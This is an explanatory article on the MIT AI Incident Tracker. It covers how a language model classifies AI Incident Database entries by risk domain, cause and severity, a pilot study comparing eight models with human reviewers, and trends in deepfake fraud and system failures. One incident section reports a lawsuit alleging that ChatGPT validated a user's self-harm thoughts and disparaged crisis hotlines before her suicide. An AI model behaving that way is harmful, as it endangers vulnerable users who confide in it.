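# The MIT AI Incident Tracker: classifying AI incidents by risk domain and severity

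## How the tracker turns news reports into classified incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a public website that sorts reported harms from artificial intelligence by cause, type of risk and severity. All its data come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI harms and near harms that the Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains. The tracker uses a language model to read the news articles and documents on file for each incident and assign standard labels. Visitors can then filter the results on interactive charts. The model has classified about 1,600 incidents, according to the tracker's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

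### What the AIID counts as an incident

The tracker adds no cases of its own, so the AIID's editors decide what it can count. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editors record publicly documented claims of harm without ruling on whether they are true, so accusations in a lawsuit can enter the database long before a court has considered them.

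An editor decides whether AI played a large enough part by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system stopped the damage. A voice-cloning scam qualifies, for example, if a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers money. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard worked as intended. The editors also normally leave out laboratory demonstrations, service outages and chatbot errors that nobody relied on.

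The database records each event as an incident, with its own number, title, date and short description, and files articles and other documents about it as reports. When a second newspaper covers the same crash, or a regulator opens an investigation into it, the editors add a new report to the existing incident, so heavy press coverage does not inflate the incident count. For campaigns, which are harder to count, Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a coordinated operation and another for a single event within it, provided that each is useful and documented in its own right.

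Editors also tag each incident with the developers, deployers, harmed parties and systems involved. These tags help researchers find cases but don't rate how severe the harm was. Researchers can't easily fill this gap by pooling several databases. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) observed that the AIID and a similar collection, AIAAIC, both showed steep growth in incidents but very different totals. They thought this was probably because the two projects interpret harm and collect cases differently.

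Hoffmann and Frase wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET tried to supply the missing structure by hand, labelling about 100 AIID incidents under its first taxonomy, from 2021. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators classified each incident independently, and peer review and random quality checks followed. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents under a revised harm taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, then discontinued the work.

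### Who built the tracker

Simon Mylius, a chartered engineer with a background in systems engineering, developed the automated alternative. He was a Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI when he presented it on the AIID's blog on 14 April 2025, with the dashboards already online. The post, *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), calls the tool a proof of concept and gives two reasons for automating. First, the number of reported incidents could grow beyond what human annotators can handle. Second, a model can reclassify old incidents whenever a taxonomy changes, which lets researchers bring data from formerly incompatible systems into one structure. Mylius later told TIME that without a comprehensive structure, it is "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets".

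The tracker now belongs to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a project of the research group MIT FutureTech. The initiative's *Team* page lists Neil Thompson as director of MIT FutureTech, Alexander Saeri as project director, Peter Slattery as engagement lead and Mylius as a project leader. Arcola AI, a separate organization, built and runs the current classification pipeline.

### The labels

The tracker takes its two main sets of labels from earlier work by the same group. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) now contains 1,612 descriptions of AI risks from 65 published classifications. Some of those classifications grouped risks by how they come about and others by the kind of hazard. The team could not fit both approaches into one scheme, so it made two.

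The Causal Taxonomy has three parts. Entity records whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that led to the harm. Intent records whether the harm was an expected outcome of someone pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional). Timing records whether the problem arose before or after deployment. Each part also has an "other" option for ambiguous cases. Timing rarely distinguishes one incident from another, since the AI Incident Database mostly collects harms from systems already in use. Of the 988 incidents in the breakdown on its *MIT* page, 958 are labeled post-deployment.

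The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

These domains had 23 subdomains when Mylius first applied them and now have 24, after the addition of one for risks from interactions between AI systems. Most of what follows concerns four of them. Subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information, covers systems that inadvertently produce or spread falsehoods. Subdomain 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use, covers people who trust an AI system too much or come to depend on it emotionally. Subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, covers systems that fail to perform reliably. Subdomain 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", also includes plagiarism and the creation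 of humiliating or sexual imagery, so a rise in 4.3 is not necessarily a rise in financial fraud.

Slattery and colleagues designed both taxonomies for risks as written documents present them, and coded each risk without adding their own interpretation. But a news story about an accident may not mention intent, and the event may fit several domains at once. The tracker's model still has to choose one label within each taxonomy. It also assigns one of four risk levels modelled on the EU AI Act: unacceptable, high, limited or minimal.

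### The two model calls

In the version Mylius described in April 2025, the tool gathered all the raw reports filed under an incident and sent two requests to the latest version of Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

The classification request came first. The model summarised the incident, identified the reported harms by category, and assigned the domain, subdomain and causal labels.

In the severity request that followed, the model received only the structured list of harms and rated how serious each one was. Mylius withheld the original articles because he had found that commentary in them contributed to misclassifications. This may be because articles describing the same injury can differ in tone, with one outraged and another dry. However, the severity ratings can't account for any harm the model overlooked while summarising, or any context the list leaves out.

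The tool then stored the results in the database behind the charts, along with a short justification for each classification. Visitors can open an incident to read the reasoning. The model wrote these justifications itself, so they can help a person find a mistake but don't show that a label is right. The tool also gave each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports had enough information to classify it reliably. Mylius knew from spot-checks that some severity ratings were inaccurate, and he asked readers to treat patterns in the data as illustrative.

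### The revision of June 2025

A major update followed two months later. According to the accompanying note, *Incident Tracker* (2025), the update was dated 23 June 2025 and covered every incident up to number 1116, nearly four times as many as CSET's annotators had labelled under their revised taxonomy. The tool now processed reports differently, so Mylius ran the whole dataset through the new version. Otherwise, differences between older and newer incidents might have resulted only from the change in the tool.

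The severity scale changed from 0–10 to 1–5, with definitions rewritten to remove ambiguities. Each incident also gained a list of possible causes, arranged in a fishbone diagram, which engineers use to group candidate explanations for a failure. The model infers these causes from press coverage, and nobody has investigated them. In two other new fields, the model lists ambiguities in the reports and alternative ways to read them. These fields are perhaps more useful for checking the tool, because they help reviewers find the records that most need a second look.

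The revision also brought in a national security assessment. The model grades an incident's impact in five areas:

- physical security and critical infrastructure
- information warfare and intelligence security
- sovereignty and government functions
- economic and technological security
- societal stability and human rights

It also classifies the threat by how imminent, novel and autonomous it is. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact Framework*, the grade applies to the main target country, and the model lists other affected nations separately. An incident can therefore rate highly for a small state even if it would hardly matter to a large one.

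The pipeline is still changing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the pipeline was using Sonnet 4 and that the team would reclassify the full database with a different model and revised instructions.

### How the severity scale works

The Domain Taxonomy describes kinds of risk but does not cover outcomes such as death or lost money, so the tracker also uses a harm severity scale. Mylius took the scale's ten harm categories from CSET's work. Five concern material damage: physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are differential treatment, toxic or malicious content, and harm to privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights. CSET's framework had left severity to a future version, so Mylius added criteria for grading the severity of harm in each category.

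The current scale has 13 categories. The three additions, listed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Psychological harm had been a conspicuous omission because Hoffmann and Frase had named it as a leading example of intangible harm.

MIT FutureTech published a full set of thresholds for the original ten categories alongside its Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. The survey asked how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. The table of thresholds adapts work by CSET and Mylius, so the tracker's instructions may differ in detail. The table's thresholds for physical harm and financial loss are as follows.

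| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None, or less than $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

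Each financial band from level 2 to level 4 spans a factor of 100, and one death receives the same rating as 99. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Thompson's slides, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, give a shortened version of the scale that closes this gap by extending the severe band to $100 billion. They also assign ambiguous cases to the lower level.

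Money and deaths can be counted, but the entries for other categories depend far more on judgement. In the same table, level 2 for differential treatment runs from "clear" to "systemic" discrimination, and level 3 from "widespread" to "institutionalized", so two careful readers could easily assign the same case to different levels.

### Two incidents on the scale

Two records from the summer of 2026 show how the labels apply. The ratings here were made by hand using the published definitions and may differ from the tracker's own.

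The first is a fraud in which an Ontario retiree reportedly lost nearly $1 million, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1532* (2026). A Facebook advertisement with an apparent deepfake (an AI-generated video) of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, drew her into a cryptocurrency scheme. The scammers later persuaded her to cash in her retirement funds, mortgage her home and take an advance on a credit card. The database groups two local news stories under this incident. Its editors dated the incident to July 2025, when the deception began, but did not create the record until June 2026.

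The causal labels are easy to assign as human, intentional and post-deployment. The subdomain is 4.3, and the video generator may have worked as its makers intended. The loss was just under $1 million, which falls in the band from $10,000 to $1 million, so the financial harm rates as minor. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Crypto Scam Defrauds Ontario Senior of $900,000* (2026), an entry in a separate incident monitor, gives a slightly lower figure that leads to the same rating. "Minor" is a strange word for an 86-year-old's loss of her life savings, but the scale measures only the sum, not what it meant to her. The OECD's entry also mentions severe emotional harm, which had no obvious place in the ten original categories.

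The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1535* (2026) concerns a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit alleges that the daughter first used ChatGPT for technical problems and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. It also alleges that ChatGPT behaved like a friend or therapist, criticised crisis hotlines and validated thoughts of self-harm, and that the conversations never triggered a human review. The record's three reports are all news coverage of the lawsuit.

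One death puts the physical harm at level 3, substantial. The other labels are less clear. Emotional reliance on a chatbot points to subdomain 5.1, but the suit also describes AI giving harmful advice or encouraging harmful action, which falls under subdomain 1.2, exposure to toxic content. The model must choose one, and the choice determines whether the incident appears under human-computer interaction or discrimination and toxicity in every chart. Judging by the chatbot's replies, the entity is probably AI, but the alleged lack of human review points to decisions by the company.

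The young woman's death is not in doubt, but ChatGPT's contribution to it is an allegation in the lawsuit. The thresholds measure only how bad an outcome was, so a death that an AI system plainly caused and one in which its role is disputed both rate as substantial. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident View*, an earlier display of individual records, gave scores for direct and indirect harm, which helps somewhat to separate such cases.

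### Where the ratings stop being comparable

Mylius wrote that each rating is relative to others in its own category and that he did not assert equivalence between levels in different categories, so the scale does not show that the death was one step worse than the fraud. The published table illustrates why: election interference, under democratic norms, is at level 2, the same level as a loss of $10,000. Even so, one of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's preset charts ranks incidents by their highest rating in any category. The chart is useful for finding serious cases, but it compares harms that the scale was not designed to compare.

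The lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. The Ontario fraud, for example, would rate as negligible for environmental damage because there was none. A large number of negligible ratings may therefore include very few small harms. One incident can also cause several types of harm, so adding up the counts across categories would count some incidents more than once.

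Because the scale rates one incident at a time, it also misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers, which is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's own example. The scale can understate fraud for the same reason. If 100 people each lost $900,000 to deepfake advertisements and the AIID's editors filed each case separately, the tracker would show 100 minor financial losses. If the editors filed the cases as one coordinated campaign, it would show a single substantial loss of $90 million.

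## How well the model's classifications match human judgement

The first evidence on the tracker's accuracy came from informal spot checks. In April 2025, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a person would give after reading the reports. He did not say how many incidents he had checked. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on a report's wording than in those that involve counting. Some ratings differed by much more, and he traced a number of these to sparse or inconsistent reports.

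That estimate predates the June 2025 revision of the severity scale. A two-point gap was a fifth of the old range but is half of the current one, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to the site's current ratings.

### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative published a more formal test on 30 June 2026, a pilot study comparing eight language models with expert reviewers. The team chose 10 incidents from the AIID, two from each of the three most common risk domains (discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system safety) and one from each of the other four.

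This selection covers every domain, but not in proportion to the database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes an export of the tracker's data from the same month. Malicious actors accounted for 567 of its 1,498 incidents (38%), while the two smallest domains, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms, together accounted for 66 (4%). The pilot's ten incidents included two from the malicious actors domain and two from the two smallest domains combined, so an average over the pilot is not an estimate of the tracker's overall accuracy.

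Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and classified each incident independently. They followed the pipeline's criteria and instructions, and the team told them to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. The agreement between their answers is the human baseline. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels, which the team used as the correct answers when evaluating the models.

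The exercise covered five sets of labels: harm severity, EU AI Act risk level, the Causal Taxonomy, and the domains and subdomains of the Domain Taxonomy. Each incident needed ten severity ratings (one for each harm category), three causal labels, and one label from each of the other sets.

The team compared Sonnet 4, the model the tracker then used, with seven alternatives. Three came from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two from Google (Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B), one from OpenAI (GPT 5.2) and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.5). The team ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it gave the same answers.

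### Exact match and quadratic weighted kappa

Exact match is the percentage of cases in which two raters choose the same label. It suits the causal, domain and subdomain labels, which have no natural order. It is cruder on an ordered scale, because it counts a disagreement between 2 and 3 the same as one between 1 and 5.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes the size of a disagreement into account and corrects for chance. The formula is:

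QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of incidents that the first rater put at level i and the second at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each rater's scores were shuffled at random among the incidents. The weight wᵢⱼ is the square of the gap between the two levels, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative score means less agreement than chance.

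Suppose two reviewers rate five incidents:

| Incident | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second reviewer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The two reviewers agree on three of the five ratings, so exact match is 60%. The squared gaps between their ratings are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.4. Pairing every rating from the first reviewer with every rating from the second gives 25 pairs, and their squared gaps average 1.2. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.4/1.2, or 0.67.

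Suppose the second reviewer had given incident E a 1 instead of a 2. Exact match stays at 60%, but the average observed gap rises to 1.0 and the gap expected by chance rises to 1.4, so QWK falls to 0.29. On the interpretation scale the pilot used, this one change lowers the pair's agreement from "substantial" to "fair".

### What the pilot found

Agreement between the two reviewers was fair on harm severity (QWK 0.31) and moderate on EU AI Act level (QWK 0.56). The team attributed the reviewers' disagreements to differences in experience, incomplete reports and taxonomies that require judgement. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the available categories overlap, so reasonable people can classify the same incident differently.

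The severity figure could be this low even if the reviewers agreed on most ratings. Most kinds of harm are absent from most incidents, so a large share of ratings are 1s. In the June export, for example, Giudici and colleagues counted 1,166 of 1,498 incidents at level 1 for direct financial harm. When most ratings are the same, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements can lower QWK sharply. If two reviewers each gave nine incidents a 1 and one incident a 3, but chose different incidents for the 3, they would agree on 80% of ratings and still have a QWK of −0.11.

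The models' results under the original instructions varied widely between sets of labels:

| Labels | Ratings compared | Results against the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 were furthest above it |
| EU AI Act level | 10 | Four of the eight models scored below chance |
| Causal | 30 | All eight models were comfortably above it |
| Domain | 10 | Most models were close to it; only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above |
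| Subdomain | 10 | The models that fell short did so by about one incident |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 performed best overall and were the only models to equal or beat Sonnet 4 on nearly every set of labels. Gemma 3 27B did well on severity and Gemini 3 Flash Preview led on domain, but both scored below chance on EU AI Act level, as did two other models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.2.

Opus 4.6 was also the most self-consistent model, repeating its own answers 94% of the time on average across the five sets. Haiku 4.5 was the least self-consistent at 69%, despite its good severity score. A model this inconsistent could move incidents between categories each time the team reran it, even with no new reports. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, so high self-consistency doesn't mean its labels are right.

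### Why the EU AI Act levels were hard to assign

The team thought the models scored badly on EU AI Act level partly because the human baseline was relatively high and partly because the models had trouble telling the levels apart. Of the errors, 43% overstated the risk and 57% understated it, so there was no strong lean in either direction.

Some of the confusion may come from the law. Its tiers depend largely on what an AI system does and how people use it, while news reports mostly describe what went wrong. In the Ontario deepfake fraud, for example, the EU AI Act's requirement to disclose deepfakes points to limited risk. But the Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, so a reader could argue that the fraud belongs under unacceptable risk. Those tiers are two levels apart, so QWK would weight the disagreement heavily.

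To improve the instructions, the team had Opus 4.6 read the reasoning behind each model's EU AI Act ratings, especially where a model had departed from the consensus. Opus 4.6 proposed five clarifications. The team tested each one separately, then all five together in a sixth prompt. Opus 4.6 with the combined prompt had the best overall result and matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five sets of labels.

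Under the original instructions, Opus 4.6 scored slightly below the baseline on subdomain. The clarifications concerned only the EU AI Act, so the subdomain improvement may have been a side effect of the new wording or ordinary variation between runs. With ten incidents, a single changed answer could account for it.

### Do the models match experts?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative concluded that language models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and are a viable way to scale the tracker. The pilot gives some support for this, but it covered only ten incidents. On the domain, subdomain and EU AI Act labels, one reclassified incident moves exact match by 10 percentage points. If a model got seven of the ten incidents right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be roughly 40% to 89%. There were more severity ratings and causal labels, but they came from the same ten incidents,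 so one confusing set of reports could affect many of them. The team treated differences of one or two incidents as noise and chose its preferred models based on patterns that held across several sets of labels.

The final result is probably also better than the model would achieve on new incidents, because the team refined the prompt on the same incidents it used for scoring. Opus 4.6 had access to the models' disagreements with the answer key when it wrote the clarifications, and the team then used that key to pick the best combination of model and prompt. Some of the improvement may come from explaining the law better, and some from fitting the prompt to quirks of the ten cases. The team would need to test on new incidents to tell how much each contributed.

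The comparison may also favour the models because the pilot study compared the two reviewers with each other, but compared each model with the reviewers' consensus. A consensus reached through discussion should contain fewer slips than either reviewer's first answers, which makes it easier for an accurate rater to match. The pilot study does not discuss this possibility.

If the model and each reviewer were right about a yes-or-no label 80% of the time, with independent errors, the reviewers would agree with each other in 68% of cases. If the reviewers then discussed their answers and reached a consensus that was 95% accurate, the model would agree with that consensus in 77% of cases. The model would appear to beat the human baseline by nine points despite being only as accurate as each reviewer. Comparing the model with each reviewer's independent answers would avoid this problem.

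*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used that fairer design for a related task. Mylius and Slattery are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku decide whether incidents matched a precisely defined question, then treated the model as one more rater alongside three or four people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement but ignores the size of a disagreement.

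For injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The model therefore agreed with individual raters more than they agreed with each other, even without a consensus key, but it was weaker on some parts of the task. When raters judged only whether the right kind of harmful event had occurred in the vehicle cases, the model's average agreement with people was 0.51, against 0.80 between people. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check. They also set aside one perfect score because a rater might have seen the model's labels.

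In a larger comparison, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in the pilot, to sort 9,001 incidents from the AIID and two other databases into the same 24 subdomains. The model had to give a supporting quotation and an explanation for every label. On 100 incidents, it reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder.

That is encouraging for subdomain labels, but the figure also covers other labels, such as who suffered the harm and which company provided the system. Because there was only one human coder, the figure can't show how often two people would have disagreed. Allmendinger and colleagues also compared Opus 5.5 with the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and found a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 on subdomain, though two models from one developer may make the same errors. The study shows what a recent model can do with a detailed codebook,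 but it did not test the tracker's own labels, rate severity or assign EU AI Act levels.

Severity ratings remain the least certain of the classifications. A model can beat the baseline of 0.31 and still disagree with the reviewers' consensus fairly often. That consensus is also uncertain, because a different pair of reviewers might have agreed on different ratings after discussion.

The pilot also tested fewer severity ratings than the tracker produces. It covered the original ten harm categories but none of the three additions, such as psychological harm. In the export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, each of those ten categories has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident. The pilot scored ten per incident and did not report separate results for the three types of harm. The export also contains ratings of 0, which the published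 scale does not define.

### The status of validation

The pilot team wants to repeat the pilot with more incidents and more reviewers for each one. They plan to keep a set of human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker's performance as they update it, which would avoid refining and scoring a prompt on the same cases. They also suggest letting the model score the relevance of every category instead of choosing only one. The Montreal lawsuit, which fits both overreliance and toxic content, could then count partly towards each.

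In November 2026, the tracker's main page and chart pages carried no notice that the team had completed its planned reclassification of the full database.

Those pages differ on the state of validation. On the main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says it has not yet completed a systematic validation study. On a chart page, it says the tool's agreement with expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two experts, and it promises an article. The same claim was already on its incident page in May 2026, before the pilot came out, so the promised article may be the pilot itself, with the notice left unchanged, or a fuller paper that has yet to appear.

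The pilot's best result came from Opus 4.6 with revised instructions, but the tracker was still using Sonnet 4 when the team published that result. The difference matters most for the EU AI Act labels, where the original instructions worked worst. On the chart page, 5% of incidents are labelled unacceptable risk and 26% high risk, and both shares could change noticeably if the team reclassifies the database.

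## What the classified incidents show about fraud, deepfakes and system failures

The largest group of incidents in the tracker involves people using AI to defraud, impersonate or manipulate others, and this group's share has grown. The published figures come from several versions of the site, most of them undated, so two percentages for the same category may not be comparable.

### Fraud and deepfakes

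The most detailed breakdown comes from an earlier version of the site, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*. Malicious actors accounted for 426 incidents, or 35% of the whole database, and for 57% of the incidents from 2025. Subdomain 4.3 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation) made up 329 of the 426, or 77%.

If 426 incidents were 35% of the total, the database then held about 1,217. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists incidents 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025, so the breakdown probably dates from that autumn or slightly later. The 57% may therefore cover only part of the year. The AIID's editors also keep adding older cases, such as the Ontario deepfake fraud.

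By June 2026, the domain's share had reached 38% in the export that Giudici and colleagues described. If no older labels changed, about half of the roughly 280 incidents added since the earlier version would belong to this domain.

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, TIME, 19 January 2026) reported that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, with scams and disinformation driving much of the increase. The annual count for the whole database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, more than doubling, and the first ten months of 2025 surpassed the total for 2024. Malicious use therefore grew much faster than the other domains combined.

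Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation algorithms were among the AI systems most often involved in incidents. Since then, according to Booth, deepfake video incidents have outnumbered those from all three combined. The tracker has recorded each system's main purpose since June 2025, and deepfake video generation is the most common purpose in both its earlier and current versions. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, video, voice and image generators together account for around half of reported incidents.

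Many incidents involve both deepfakes and fraud, but some involve only one. In a separate count of 346 AIID incidents, summarised by TechRound, the news site Cybernews found 179 with fake audio, video or images and 132 with fraud, including 107 with both. That leaves 72 deepfake incidents without fraud, about 40% of the deepfake total, and 25 fraud incidents without a deepfake. Some of the deepfakes that did not involve fraud could still fall under subdomain 4.3, which includes humiliating and sexual imagery.

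One fraud victim, a woman in Florida, lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice. Her loss would rate as minor on the tracker's scale, and so would the Ontario retiree's much larger loss.

The records often don't identify the company whose tools the scammers used. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta, which owns both platforms, but leave out the tools used to create the scams. The tracker therefore shows that deepfake scams are common in the database, but often not which products make them possible.

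In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* of subdomains, most incidents in the malicious actors domain from the previous three years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks. The experts in the Delphi survey placed cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm among the three most severe AI risks for the next five years, according to Thompson. These results are compatible because the experts were assessing future severity, while the tracker counts past events. Mylius told TIME that he expected many more cyberattacks with significant financial losses "in the very near future".

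### System failures and other domains

Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents involving fraud rose, while the share in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, fell. This subdomain includes failures such as an autonomous vehicle not detecting a cyclist, and it accounts for nearly all incidents in the AI system safety domain.

The share of incidents that are robustness failures can fall even as the number of failures rises. Suppose the AIID recorded 100 incidents in one year, 40 of them robustness failures, and 240 the next year, 60 of them robustness failures. The number of failures would have risen by half, but their share would have dropped from 40% to 25%.

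The share of incidents classified under AI system safety fell from 26% to 22% between two versions of the tracker, but the count barely changed. An early breakdown on the AI Incident Database's own site listed 261 of 988 incidents under this domain. The later version had about 1,217 incidents, and 22% of those is roughly 268. Because of rounding, the later count could be anywhere from about 258 to 278, so it may have risen or fallen slightly.

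Human-computer interaction incidents rose in 2025, according to Booth. They include cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", in which people develop delusions during conversations with a chatbot. But human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms together made up only about 4% of incidents in the June 2026 export, the same share as in the early breakdown (40 of 988), so even a steep rise in chatbot cases would hardly change the overall distribution across domains.

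Booth reported that incidents involving discrimination fell in 2025. The subdomain timeline also shows that, within the discrimination and toxicity domain, the share of incidents involving exposure to toxic content has grown since 2020, while the share involving unfair discrimination has shrunk.

The causal labels show a similar trend to the fraud figures. The share of incidents that the model labelled intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share it attributed to humans rather than AI. The number attributed to fully autonomous systems has fallen each year since 2022, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact*. About 2% of incidents arose before deployment.

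A surge in voice-cloning scams would push up all four figures, so these trends are not separate pieces of evidence. When a scammer clones someone's voice to steal money, the model will usually label the incident as fraud, human-caused and intentional, and record a voice generator as the system.

### Severity and national security

The number of incidents with moderate or high severity scores in several harm categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*. The database grew by 50%, so these incidents also became a larger share of the total. Malicious actors account for a growing proportion of these incidents.

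Some incidents score high in several categories because they involve several kinds of harm. A deepfake scam can cause financial loss and also involve malicious content or an invasion of privacy, while a failed delivery robot may damage only property. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a change in the types of incident, even if no one kind of harm has become worse.

National security ratings rose more sharply. The model gave 10 incidents from 2023 an overall impact of 4 or more, and 29 from 2024. Among incidents with non-negligible impact, the share it classed as near-term or immediate threats also increased from 2019 to 2024. Because the counts are small, a few misratings around the threshold would noticeably change the growth rate. The June 2026 pilot did not test the national security ratings, so there is no human baseline for judging how common such errors are.

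The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental harm. The AIID records specific events, so it is poorly suited to tracking gradual effects such as the electricity use of data centres.

Toxic and malicious content shows the opposite pattern, with fewer negligible ratings each year over the previous seven years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes this as an increase in severity. But negligible ratings include incidents with no such harm, so toxic content may have become more common without typical cases becoming worse.

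### Differences between versions

The main shares changed as follows. The early AIID breakdown probably dates from around the tracker's launch in April 2025.

| | Early AIID breakdown | Earlier tracker version | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total incidents | 988 | About 1,217 | 1,498 in June; about 1,600 on the current home page |
| Malicious actors | 29% | 35% | 38% in June |
| AI system safety | 26% | 22% | Second-largest domain |
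| Intentional | 42% | 51% | About half |
| Pre-deployment | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| EU AI Act: unacceptable risk | Not listed | 3% | 5% |
| EU AI Act: high risk | Not listed | 35% | 26% |

In the early breakdown, robustness failures were the largest subdomain, with 253 incidents, and fraud was second, with 193. The malicious actors domain already had slightly more incidents than AI system safety because it also included 84 incidents of disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. By the next version, fraud had reached 329 incidents and passed robustness failures.

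New incidents could explain most of this change. Between those two versions, the malicious actors domain gained 143 incidents, or 62% of the roughly 229 that the whole database gained. That is close to the domain's 57% share of incidents from 2025. But Mylius also reclassified the whole dataset in June 2025, so some older incidents may have moved between subdomains.

The EU AI Act figures are harder to explain this way. The number of high-risk incidents would be roughly 425 in the earlier version (35% of about 1,217) and 416 in the current one (26% of 1,600), so it would have stayed flat or fallen slightly while the database grew by nearly 400 incidents. If the older labels had not changed, almost none of the new incidents could have been high risk.

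The share of incidents classified as unacceptable risk rose from 3% to 5%, which raises a similar question. The rise implies an increase from about 37 incidents to 80, so about 11% of the new incidents would have to fall in this tier. An intermediate version of the site, which still used ten harm categories, put the share for 2025 at only 4%.

The drop from 35% to 26% is weak evidence that high-risk uses of AI have become less common, because the published figures do not separate the effect of new incidents from that of changes to the classifier. It seems more likely that the model relabelled some older incidents than that the kind of incidents reported changed suddenly. The EU AI Act levels were also especially hard for the models in the pilot to assign. To separate the two effects, the MIT AI Risk Initiative would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same incidents and publish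 both results.

### Is misinformation rising?

Sources conflict on the trend in misinformation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* of risk classifications, from an earlier version of the site, describes a clear year-on-year rise since 2022 in the share of false or misleading information (subdomain 3.1). Booth reported that AI-generated misinformation decreased in 2025. The current trends page still lists a rise in fraud but no longer mentions one in misinformation.

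The conflict may have arisen because the earlier text relied on data from only part of 2025, or because a later version of the classifier moved incidents out of the category. The difference between shares and counts does not explain it, because if the number of misinformation incidents fell in 2025 while the total rose, their share must have fallen too. One statement concerns a subdomain and the other apparently a whole domain, but that does not explain the conflict either, because subdomain 3.1 accounted for 105 of the 109 misinformation incidents in the early breakdown.

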